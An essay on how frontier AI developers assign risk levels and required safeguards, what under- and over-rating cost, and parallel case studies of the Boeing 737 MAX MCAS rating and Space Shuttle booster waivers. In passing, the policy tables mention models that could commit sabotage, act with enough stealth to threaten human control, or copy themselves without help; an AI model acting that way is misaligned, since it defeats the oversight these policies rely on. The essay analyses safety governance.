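# When a frontier AI model is given the wrong risk level

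## How a risk level decides which safeguards are required

A risk level, or tier, is a class in which an AI developer places a model based on the harm the model could make possible. The developer attaches a set of safeguards, or measures that lower risk, to each level. Safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use, isolating it from the internet, limiting access to it, and protecting its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy. Companies apply these levels to their frontier models, the most capable models of their day.

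METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve developers with published policies of this kind in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The companies adopted these policies voluntarily. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on them, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI.

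### Severity, likelihood and capability

Severity is how bad a harm would be if it occurred, and likelihood is how probable it is. A burst water pipe is far more likely than an asteroid strike on a city, but far less severe. Comparing risks normally requires both measures, because a rare disaster can matter more than a common nuisance.

Frontier policies cover only severe harms, though developers set different thresholds for severity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for rating dangerous capabilities, covers harms on the order of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from a single incident.

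Likelihood is harder to pin down, because there is no record of AI-assisted epidemics from which to estimate a rate. Developers therefore ask what a model can do. A capability threshold describes an ability that moves any model that has it to a higher risk level. In biology, for example, a model reaches OpenAI's High level if it can give a novice meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice. According to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind sets its thresholds by tracing the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then identifying the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow one of them.

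A capability threshold is only a partial proxy for the likelihood of harm. It doesn't account for how many people want to build a weapon, how often they would get past the model's refusals, or whether the model tends to act against instructions. Developers consider these factors when they estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, but by then the risk level has already determined which safeguards are required.

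### The level as a switch

A model's abilities increase gradually, but the developer's duties increase in steps. If a model reaches none of Google DeepMind's levels, the company will treat it as "deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk" and may go on to develop and release it. At OpenAI, if a model's automated test scores stay below thresholds the company set in advance, the internal reviewers may recommend no further action.

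Suppose two reviewers at OpenAI read the same biology results. One thinks the model's help to a novice is meaningful, and the other thinks it falls just short. They hold nearly the same view of the model. If the company sides with the first, it must bring its security up to the High standard and have protections against misuse in place before release. If it sides with the second, the policy requires neither.

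In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical, the higher of its two risk levels, for the hacking abilities of Astra, a model it had not yet released. Until then, OpenAI had required its new monitoring system for training runs and tests in which a model of Astra's class used software tools. After the announcement, it required the system whenever Astra used tools, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI extended the requirement because it could not rule out the Critical level, though it had not yet concluded that Astra had reached it.

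Developers try to make these thresholds less abrupt by acting before a model reaches them. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, so that a model gets a closer assessment before it reaches one. OpenAI commits to starting work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. These measures give developers more time, but someone still has to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

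Tests often cannot settle whether a model has reached a risk threshold. Their results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out all that a model can do. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers gave it poor tools or too few attempts. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. High scores can be ambiguous too. OpenAI notes that some tests can help rule out a threshold, but that passing them does not show that a model has reached it. Ruling out a threshold, which means showing with enough evidence that a model has not reached it, is also getting harder. Anthropic (2026) reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the company's threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence now took more subjective judgement than it would like.

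When a developer can neither show that a model has crossed a risk threshold nor rule it out, the model's risk level depends on where the burden of proof lies. OpenAI states that it has sometimes treated models as over a threshold because it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had crossed it. A company that required proof of a crossing would give the same models a lower risk level based on the same results.

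### The ladders at three developers

OpenAI's policy has two risk levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The current version is version 2, from April 2025. In May 2026, the company called it the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). In August, it announced that it would revise the policy. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework for its newer training safeguards.

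Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind's framework is at version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026.

| Level | Trigger | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | The model significantly increases an existing route to severe harm | High-standard security; for biology and cyber, safeguards against misuse before release; for cyber, also safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
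| OpenAI: Critical | The model opens a new kind of route to severe harm, without precedent | Safeguards during development as well; a halt to development until OpenAI has specified them |
| Anthropic: known chemical or biological weapons | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections |
| Anthropic: novel chemical or biological weapons | The model can stand in for scarce, world-leading specialists | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, over a wider range of uses |
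| Anthropic: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely heavily on the model, and it could plausibly commit sabotage with lasting effects | Publish its capabilities, its tendencies, the monitoring and the overall risk |
| Anthropic: automated research | The model can replace all research staff at competitive cost, or AI dramatically speeds up AI progress | Advanced security projects, logs of all critical AI development, outside review of the published risk report |
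| Google DeepMind: Tracked Capability Level | Material risk of significant but not severe harm from weapons, or enough stealth and awareness to threaten human control | Assess the remaining risk and reduce it to an acceptable level |
| Google DeepMind: Critical Capability Level, misuse | The model adds to expected harm at severe scale through weapons, cyberattack or manipulation | Safeguards and a safety case before external release; security level 2+ |
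| Google DeepMind: Critical Capability Level, AI research | AI substantially accelerates AI progress, or can do the work of any of Google's AI research teams | The same before release and before high-risk internal use; security level 3 or 4 |

In the table, ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's name for a numbered set of safeguards. ASL-3 includes classifiers (smaller models that screen what users ask and what the main model answers), access controls for trusted users, rewards for people who report ways around the protections, and tighter security. Anthropic once defined future levels the same way and promised to pause if the safeguards were not ready, but since February 2026 it has used the ASL names only for safeguards already in place. The table lists what Anthropic plans to do as a company. Its policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic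 does not commit to following alone.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Google DeepMind takes its numbered security levels from a scale for protecting model weights by the research organisation RAND. The company added Level 2+, which includes extra measures against insiders and well-funded criminal groups.

A risk level determines which safeguards a company's framework calls for, but the company can sometimes relax them, partly in response to what competitors do. Google DeepMind may accept weaker security than it recommends if the protection matches what other companies give to similar models, or if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must establish that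 the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it publicly, and stay more protective than the rival.

### Who assigns the level

OpenAI's process starts with what it calls scalable evaluations, automated tests that serve as proxies for the ability described in a threshold. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", which may involve attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or tests by outsiders.

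When the group finds that a model has crossed a threshold, it also reviews a Safeguards Report, which describes how severe harm could occur, the protection against each route to harm, and the evidence that the protection works. The group then recommends that OpenAI release the model, test the safeguards further, or change the plan.

The group makes these recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership makes every final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. The policy defines leadership as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, as well as its chair, whose decision is final within the group. Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster" under the policy. The board of directors' Safety and Security Committee oversees the leadership and can demand reports, review decisions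 and reverse them.

The chief executive, who decides on the release, therefore also appoints the group that judges the evidence. A careful group can still reach an unwelcome finding, but the only formal check on the chief executive is a board committee, and that check works only if the committee intervenes. External assessors, meaning people or bodies outside the developer who test a model or review its rating, take part when OpenAI considers deeper testing warranted and finds it "available and feasible". Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and may report suspected breaches.

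Anthropic concentrates the decision similarly. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, jointly decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. Anthropic requires both bodies' approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function", without naming it. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the company's governance section thin and criticises its reliance on internal judgement.

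### Four kinds of error

A model is under-rated when its developer assigns it a lower risk level than the facts warrant. The developer then lacks safeguards that its own policy requires at the correct level, and has no particular reason to notice, because it has met every requirement for the level it assigned.

Over-rating is the opposite mistake, where the burden of the safeguards outweighs their benefit. Part of that burden falls on the developer, in computing power, staff time and delay, and part falls on users. OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its checks on that model would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including the work of people defending computer systems against attack.

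A developer can also choose the right level but fail to carry out the duties that go with it. Better tests of the model would not fix this, because the rating is already correct. A related problem is failing to test the model properly. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and that some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in steps or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in each instance. Still, weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, which can lead the developer to give it too low a risk level.

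Finally, a policy may set its thresholds in the wrong place. A rater can then apply the policy correctly and still give a model safeguards that do not fit the danger. Anthropic's original policy required stronger safeguards for a model with a certain ability to survive and copy itself without human help. In October 2024 the company changed the policy so that this ability would prompt only further testing, because it had concluded that the abilities it had described did not call for ASL-3. It reworded its threshold for automated research in July 2026, and conceded that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". Google DeepMind found a gap at the lower end of its scale, and in April 2026 added its Tracked Capability Levels for harms that are significant but not severe.

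In 2025, OpenAI removed the Low and Medium levels from its risk scale, saying they had played no part in its decisions. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the lower levels had helped people think about how dangerous different models were. He conceded that every current model would reach Medium anyway and that everyone had agreed Medium models were fit for release.

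The companies also define their thresholds differently. One of OpenAI's two tests for Critical self-improvement is that a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic looks for a doubling of the pace of progress that plausibly comes from automation and seems likely to speed up further. A sustained doubling could therefore meet Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's. Both companies could apply their policies correctly and still have different duties for equally capable models.

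### What a wrong level costs: an invented example

The figures in this example are made up. A company is unsure whether its new model belongs in the higher of two risk levels. The safeguards for that level cost 20 units, and they avert 1,000 units of harm if the model belongs there and none if it does not.

Call the chance that the model belongs in the higher level *p*. The safeguards avert *p* × 1,000 units of harm on average, so for society as a whole they are worth having when

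*p* × 1,000 > 20, that is, when *p* > 2%.

The figure is low because under-rating a model does much more damage than over-rating it. Over-rating wastes 20 units. Under-rating allows 1,000 units of harm and saves 20, for a net loss of 980. One under-rating is as bad as 49 over-ratings, so a policy that hardly ever over-rated a model would be a bad one.

Now suppose that the company pays for all of the safeguards but would bear only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its own property. The rest falls on strangers. In the company's own accounts the safeguards avert *p* × 100 units, and it gains from rating up only when

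*p* × 100 > 20, that is, when *p* > 20%.

At a chance of 10%, the safeguards avert 100 units of harm on average and cost 20, so society gains 80 by having them. But the company would spend 20 units to spare itself only 10, so it does better with the lower rating.

Both sides can be honest about the evidence and still disagree about how much doubt justifies the higher level. If there is a 10% chance that the model belongs there, both can correctly say that it probably belongs in the lower level. But they will choose different levels whenever that chance is between 2% and 20%. Making the company bear more of the harm narrows this range. At a 10% chance, it would have to bear more than a fifth of the harm before choosing the higher level was in its interest.

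The real quantities are far less certain. If the safeguards stopped only half the harm, the two cut-offs would double, to 4% and 40%. A company that feared for its reputation might act as though it bore much more than a tenth of the harm, while one that could not pay for all the damage from its worst accident might act as though it bore less.

The same difference affects how much testing a company will pay for. Suppose a perfect test could reveal which level a model belongs in, and there is a 10% chance that it belongs in the higher one. Without the test, society would spend 20 units on safeguards every time. With it, society would spend them one time in ten, an average of 2 units, so the test is worth up to 18 units to society. The company would go without safeguards if it had no test, and expect to lose 10 units. With the test it would also spend an average of 2, so it would pay at most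 8 for the test. If the test costs 12 units, the company will not buy it and will release the model at the lower level without knowing whether that level is right.

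## Boeing's 737 MAX: a flight-control failure rated too low

Civil aviation tied design duties to risk classes decades before AI developers did. The manufacturer of a new airliner lists the ways each system could fail, works out how each failure would affect the flight, and classifies it as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The class sets a numerical limit on how often the failure may occur and determines what the manufacturer must prove. On the 737 MAX, Boeing classified unintended operation of MCAS, a flight-control function, as major in normal flight. That failure contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

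### What each failure class requires

Boeing set the American and European rules side by side in its safety analysis of the aircraft's trim system. The European text has a requirement for each class of failure, and European guidance expresses those requirements as numbers.

| Class | Effect of the failure | Permitted probability per flight hour | What the manufacturer has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
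| Major | Less control, less back-up or more work for the crew | Remote: at most about 1 in 100,000 | Show that the system meets the requirements for the class |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote: at most about 1 in 10 million | Also carry out a failure modes and effects analysis and a fault tree analysis |
| Catastrophic | No safe continuation of the flight, usually with many deaths | Extremely improbable: at most about 1 in 1 billion | The same analyses; also ensure that no single failure can cause it |

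A failure's class depends only on its severity. The class then sets the maximum probability of failure the design must meet, which is a hundred times lower for each step up in severity.

Of the two analyses in the table, a failure modes and effects analysis starts from a broken part and follows the consequences, while a fault tree starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. According to AirInsight, an aviation analysis site that summarised the findings of Indonesian investigators, Boeing had to do these analyses only for failures that were hazardous or catastrophic.

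The American rule at the time was coarser, with two classes of failure. A failure had to be extremely improbable if it would prevent continued safe flight and landing, and improbable if it would leave the aircraft or crew less able to cope. A separate American rule required that after any single flight-control failure, whatever its class, the crew could keep flying and land without exceptional skill or strength.

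### What MCAS did

MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, was software in the flight-control computers. Boeing had given the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them higher and farther forward. When the nose was high, the new engines made the control column feel lighter than American rules allow. MCAS restored the heavier feel by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020) noted in a summary of its review of the aircraft that airliners seldom fly in these conditions.

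MCAS worked only in manual flight with the wing flaps retracted. It switched on when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, passed a threshold. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down during an ordinary climb.

This happened on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, found in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) that a repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor and nobody had noticed. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board, the two readings differed by 59 degrees.

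### "Major" in normal flight, "hazardous" in extreme manoeuvres

Accounts differ on whether Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS "major" or "hazardous". Both accounts can be right, because Boeing rated the failure separately for different parts of the flight envelope (the range of speeds, loads and attitudes in which an aircraft can fly).

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, reviewed Boeing's analysis. Its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that Boeing rated an MCAS malfunction in the normal flight envelope as "major", even if it moved the stabiliser as far as MCAS could. The Seattle Times reported in March 2019 that Boeing rated the same malfunction "hazardous" in an extreme manoeuvre, such as a banked, descending spiral. Both accident flights were climbing away from an airport, so the "major" rating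 applied to them.

Boeing gave the NTSB three reasons for that rating. Pilots would readily notice the movement from the turning trim wheel, the changing flight path or the heavier column. They could return to level flight with the column alone or with the trim switches. If the stabiliser kept moving, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure, which includes using two switches to cut power to the trim motor.

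All three reasons concern the pilots. Boeing rated the failure by its effects after a correct crew response, so the class was only as reliable as Boeing's prediction of that response. Boeing told the NTSB that it made the same assumptions for all its aircraft models, and the NTSB agreed that these assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. Boeing could therefore follow the accepted method and still rate the failure too low.

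### How the rating went wrong

Boeing assumed that a crew would deal correctly with a malfunction within three seconds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). AirlineRatings, an airline safety site, traced the figure to FAA guidance. Flight data from the Ethiopian flight show a much slower response. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain began to trim against it about three seconds after it stopped, some 12 seconds after it had started. His first trim input corrected only part of the movement.

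Boeing already had a reason to doubt the assumption. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unintended activation in a simulator, and called the result catastrophic. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes the test and accuses Boeing of keeping the result from the FAA. One slow response is weak evidence of how the average crew would perform, but it was a good reason to test more pilots, because a test pilot in a simulator has advantages that an airline crew on a routine flight lacks.

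The tests behind the rating also left out most of what a crew would face. Boeing's engineers moved the simulated stabiliser directly, without simulating the faulty sensor that would set MCAS off. The pilots in the simulator saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the column grow heavier. On the accident flights, the false reading also triggered the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing said it had wanted to test the response to MCAS whatever the cause. The NTSB replied that so many alerts at once make it harder to tell which procedure comes first. Testing under conditions milder than the real ones made the danger look smaller, as weak elicitation does in an AI test.

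During development, Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed the possibility that MCAS might activate repeatedly and "deemed it no worse than single unintended MCAS activation", according to the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), the report of an independent panel that examined Boeing's repairs. The engineers and test pilots expected the pilot to cancel each movement completely with the trim switches.

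But using those switches also reset MCAS. Five seconds after the pilot released them, MCAS pushed the nose down again if the sensor still showed a high angle. It moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount each time, regardless of the stabiliser's position, so any movement the pilot had not corrected accumulated. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew fully countered each activation until the last few, which they countered only partly. Boeing had rated the failure "major" partly on the grounds that a crew could hold the nose up with the column alone, but the FAA found that they could not do so after enough uncorrected movement. When the advisory board's pilots tried the scenario, they needed considerable attention and repeated use of the switches to keep control.

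Some evidence supported Boeing's rating. A different Lion Air crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight. After MCAS activated several times, the captain cut off the trim motor, switched it back on, saw the problem return, cut it off again and landed at his destination. The FAA concluded that an average crew with no knowledge of MCAS could handle the failure. However, the NTSB found that none of the three crews, including the one that landed safely, had responded as Boeing assumed. Three flights are too few to estimate how often crews would fail, but two fatal crashes in three flights are hard to reconcile with a hazard class defined by extra work and reduced control.

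### A larger movement under the same rating

Boeing originally designed MCAS for high speeds, with a limit of 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement. In March 2016 it extended MCAS to lower speeds, with a limit of 2.5 degrees. The Indonesian investigators found that this version could move the stabiliser much further than Boeing's first safety assessment had assumed, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019).

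The NTSB reported that pilots tried the stronger version of MCAS in a motion simulator and that Boeing decided its hazard class had not changed. The common account that Boeing never rated this version is therefore not quite right. Boeing argued that the stabiliser has less effect at low speed, so MCAS needs to move it further there to achieve the same result.

The change did make slow reactions more costly, as a short calculation shows. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so it reached the old limit in

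0.6 ÷ 0.27 = 2.2 seconds,

and the new one in

2.5 ÷ 0.27 = 9.3 seconds.

Under the old limit, a pilot who reacted after three seconds and one who reacted after ten both faced 0.6 degrees of stabilizer movement. The new limit left the faster pilot facing 0.8 degrees and the slower one 2.5, about three times as much. Assuming a three-second response had made little difference in the original design, at least for a single activation, but now the size of the upset depended on how quickly the crew responded.

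It is unclear how thoroughly Boeing tested the larger movement. Boeing told the NTSB that its simulator tests had covered an activation to the maximum limit, but AirlineRatings, reporting on the Indonesian investigation, wrote that Boeing had tested neither the full 2.5 degrees nor repeated activation. Even by Boeing's account, the tests did not include the alerts that come with a failed sensor, so the 2016 check could not have exposed that weakness.

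The FAA invited nine foreign aviation authorities to join a review of the MAX's certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that Boeing had also failed to update its hazard assessment and safety analysis consistently as MCAS changed, and had not identified how the changes might add to the crew's workload. FAA staff who relied on the older documents were therefore assessing a less powerful version of MCAS than the one Boeing was building.

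### Would a higher class have required a second sensor?

The Indonesian investigators concluded that MCAS needed a fail-safe design with redundancy, in which a second component guards against the failure of the first. Whether a higher rating would have led Boeing to such a design depends on how much higher it was. Suppose, for illustration, that a sensor gives a falsely high reading once in 100,000 flight hours. A system that depends on this sensor alone just meets the target for a major failure, but misses the target for a hazardous failure by a factor of 100 and the target for a catastrophic failure by a factor of 10,000.

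Now suppose that MCAS activates only if two such sensors both show a high angle. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 billion,

which meets every target in the table. Real sensors are not fully independent, since the same repair shop could miscalibrate both. Still, a comparison of the two readings would have caught the fault on each accident flight.

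A "hazardous" rating in normal flight would therefore have made the single-sensor design harder to justify against the numerical target, and would have called for the analyses in the table. It would not have banned dependence on one sensor outright, because the European ban on single failures applies only to catastrophic ones. The target was easier to meet under the "hazardous" rating that Boeing gave to extreme manoeuvres, because a safety analysis can allow for how rarely an airliner is in one.

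The "major" rating alone does not explain why the design relied on a single sensor. A separate American rule on flight controls already required safe flight after any single failure, and Boeing asserted that the aircraft complied, based on a failure modes and effects analysis and a fault tree analysis of the whole trim system. But an analyst who assumes that the pilot will promptly correct a false activation will conclude that one failed sensor does not prevent a safe landing. That assumption produced the "major" rating and also made the single sensor look acceptable under the flight-control rule. A reviewer who corrected the rating but kept the assumption might still have approved the design.

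Boeing's reuse of older work also contributed. MCAS extended the speed trim system on earlier 737s, and the international reviewers found that Boeing had carried over data, architecture and assumptions without checking in enough detail that they still suited the aircraft. The aircraft already carried a second sensor, so hardware did not prevent MCAS from using both. The aircraft was also supposed to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but because of an error in the display software, the warning worked only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack gauge.

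### Training costs, the schedule and what Boeing told the regulator

Boeing sold the MAX as an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly after a short computer course, without simulator training. According to the House Committee, Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. A prominent new flight-control function made that requirement more likely. The committee found that in 2013 Boeing employees noted that presenting MCAS as new could have a greater effect on certification and training, and proposed describing it outside the company as an addition to the speed trim system.

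The committee also described heavy pressure on the programme to catch up with Airbus's rival A320neo, including a countdown clock in a meeting room. Managers rejected synthetic airspeed, a system that can help expose false sensor readings, partly because of its cost and its possible effect on pilot training.

During certification, Boeing removed MCAS from the draft flight crew manual. The international reviewers found that, as a result, the FAA board that sets training requirements did not fully understand MCAS and could not judge what pilots needed to learn. In a 2021 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training specialists about the speeds at which MCAS worked. Prosecutors charged only one of the two pilots, and a jury later acquitted him.

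This evidence bears mainly on training and on what the FAA knew. It shows that Boeing had a motive to keep MCAS inconspicuous, and a higher failure class would have drawn attention to it. It does not establish that the engineers who chose "major" did so to save money, since a standard method gave them that answer. Commercial pressure may have mattered more later, when the test pilot's slow response and the larger stabiliser movement gave Boeing reasons to reopen the question. By then, a higher class threatened the schedule and the training promise. In the invented example above, these costs correspond to a rise in the firm's private cut-off for choosing a higher rating.

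Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with FAA regulations. The House Committee argued that if two aircraft of a compliant design could crash less than five months apart, the regulations themselves were at fault.

### Certification by Boeing's own employees

The FAA checks only some parts of a new aircraft itself. American law lets it delegate approvals to qualified private persons, and it had authorised an organisation within Boeing to make many of them. Boeing paid the organisation's engineers, but they acted for the FAA when they found that a design met the rules. An FAA office near Boeing's factories supervised them and also certified the parts that the FAA had not delegated.

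Most aviation authorities use delegation because manufacturers employ much of the available expertise. The international reviewers wrote that delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged. On the MAX, the FAA delegated a high proportion of the approvals, while its own office was short of staff and some of its engineers had little experience with key technical aspects of the aircraft. The FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work on it was adequate.

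Boeing had also spread its description of MCAS across so many documents that the reviewers found it hard to tell whether the aircraft fully complied. None of the documents submitted to the FAA contained an evaluation of the function as a whole. With such documents, a regulator could check that each part matched its stated class but had little basis for questioning the class.

The international reviewers heard reports of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA. The House Committee cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey measured perceptions, so it cannot show whether pressure changed any particular finding. The committee was also a political body with a case to make, but the reviewers, who had no stake in American politics, raised the same concern.

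Although some inquiries blamed the system of delegation, a special committee of the US Department of Transportation concluded in January 2020 that the FAA's certification process was effective and had contributed to aviation's safety record. That record is strong evidence that delegation usually works, but weaker evidence about a case in which the manufacturer's assumption was wrong and the regulator lacked the knowledge to challenge it. The FAA responded by delegating none of the approvals for the MCAS redesign, and its staff spent more than 60,000 hours on the review.

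### The FAA's estimate after the first crash

A week after the Lion Air crash, the FAA judged that MCAS required urgent action. On 7 November 2018 it ordered airlines to use an expanded procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which told pilots to cut off the trim motor and leave it off for the rest of the flight. The order did not name MCAS. The FAA meant the order as an interim measure until Boeing changed the software.

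Within weeks, the FAA also estimated that the flaw, if left uncorrected, could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, according to the House Committee, but the aircraft stayed in service. If the fleet flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would average one every two years.

The FAA's decision was less reckless than the total suggests. The estimate covered decades without a permanent repair, and the FAA expected one within months. At the same average rate, the expected number of crashes in half a year would be a quarter of one, and lower while the fleet was still small. Yet this was a large risk for a failure still officially classed as "major", and the limit for failures that could kill many people would have been far lower. By this point, the FAA had assumed in its own estimate that a false activation could destroy an aircraft.

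The interim measure again relied on the pilots. The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest they used them. But the aircraft was already badly out of trim, and with the motor off the crew had to turn a wheel by hand to correct it. The first officer reported this was not working. Boeing later gave the advisory board data showing that turning the wheel could take more than 50 pounds of force. The flight data suggest that power to the motor then came back on. Five seconds after two brief trim inputs, MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the crash, when satellite data and wreckage linked the crash to the first one.

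### Rating the redesigned system

Boeing's new software compares the two angle-of-attack sensors and turns MCAS off for the rest of the flight if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS can activate only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it stops before the pilots lose the ability to control the aircraft with the column alone. The FAA required every U.S. airline pilot to complete special training, including a session in a full flight simulator, before flying the MAX again.

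Boeing and the FAA also changed how they rated failures. Boeing combined its separate analyses into one that covered MCAS and the systems connected to it. FAA test pilots helped determine the failure classes, using a simulator that the FAA had checked against the design. Boeing and the FAA also watched four airline crews deal with realistic failures, including a sensor breaking off at take-off. Four crews are a small sample, but they faced the alerts that the original tests had left out. Boeing and its supplier developed the new software to Level A, the most demanding standard, used for software whose failure could be catastrophic.

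The new scrutiny turned up another failure that pilots had to correct quickly. In simulator tests, two very unlikely faults in the processor and memory of a flight-control computer moved the stabiliser nose-down in a way that the FAA's office found unacceptable. After discussions with that office, Boeing reclassified the faults as catastrophic. Under the rules for that class, rarity alone did not make a single fault acceptable, so Boeing made each of the aircraft's two flight-control computers monitor the other and shut down a false command without waiting for the crew.

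## The Space Shuttle: a correct top rating waived, and a warning downgraded

Boeing put an MCAS failure in too low a class, so the requirements of the higher classes never applied. NASA correctly moved a Space Shuttle booster joint into its most serious category in December 1982, but then waived the category's requirements and kept flying. The joint failed on 28 January 1986, destroying the shuttle Challenger and killing its crew of seven. NASA lost the shuttle Columbia and its crew of seven in 2003, three months after managers had given a warning sign a milder label than usual.

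Each shuttle had a large external fuel tank, two solid-fuel rocket boosters, and an orbiter that carried the crew. Challenger's fault was in a booster, and Columbia's was in the foam that insulated the tank.

### NASA's criticality categories

NASA sorted the Shuttle's components by the worst outcome their failure could cause. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* describes the categories.

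| Category | Result of failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | Loss of life or vehicle |
| 1R | Loss of life or vehicle, but only if the back-up fails too |
| 2 | Loss of the mission |
| 2R | Loss of the mission, but only if the back-up fails too |
| 3 | Anything less |

NASA's analysts had to assume the most adverse conditions when they assigned a category, whereas Boeing had counted on a correct response from pilots.

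Programme rules required most systems to be fail-safe, meaning that the Shuttle could still end its mission safely after a failure. A component that fell short went into category 1, the top category, and could fly only if NASA signed a waiver. Aviation's catastrophic class is stricter, because it bans designs that depend on a single part.

### The booster joint moves to category 1

Morton Thiokol, the contractor, built each booster from steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each "field joint" between segments, with the second as a backup to the first. A pressure test in 1977 showed that the joint bent open under load, although Thiokol had expected it to close. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, objected at once. One of them, Leon Ray, called leaving the design alone "unacceptable" and drafted a 1978 memo warning of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic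 failure".

NASA nevertheless put the joint in category 1R in November 1980. It acknowledged in the entry that nobody knew whether the second ring would seal if the first failed after pressure had passed about 40% of its maximum. Arnold Aldrich, who later managed the Shuttle programme, told the commission that he would put a joint with that description in category 1. So NASA under-rated the joint for two years. Further tests persuaded Marshall's managers that they could not rely on the second ring, and on 17 December 1982 they moved the joint to category 1. The new entry listed the effect of a leak as loss of the mission, vehicle and crew.

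On 28 March 1983 Michael Weeks, an official at NASA headquarters, approved the waiver that the new category required. The next shuttle flew a week later, and two Shuttle officials told the commission that NASA had approved the waiver so that this flight could go ahead. Weeks denied any connection. Twenty flights, including Challenger's last, launched after he approved the waiver.

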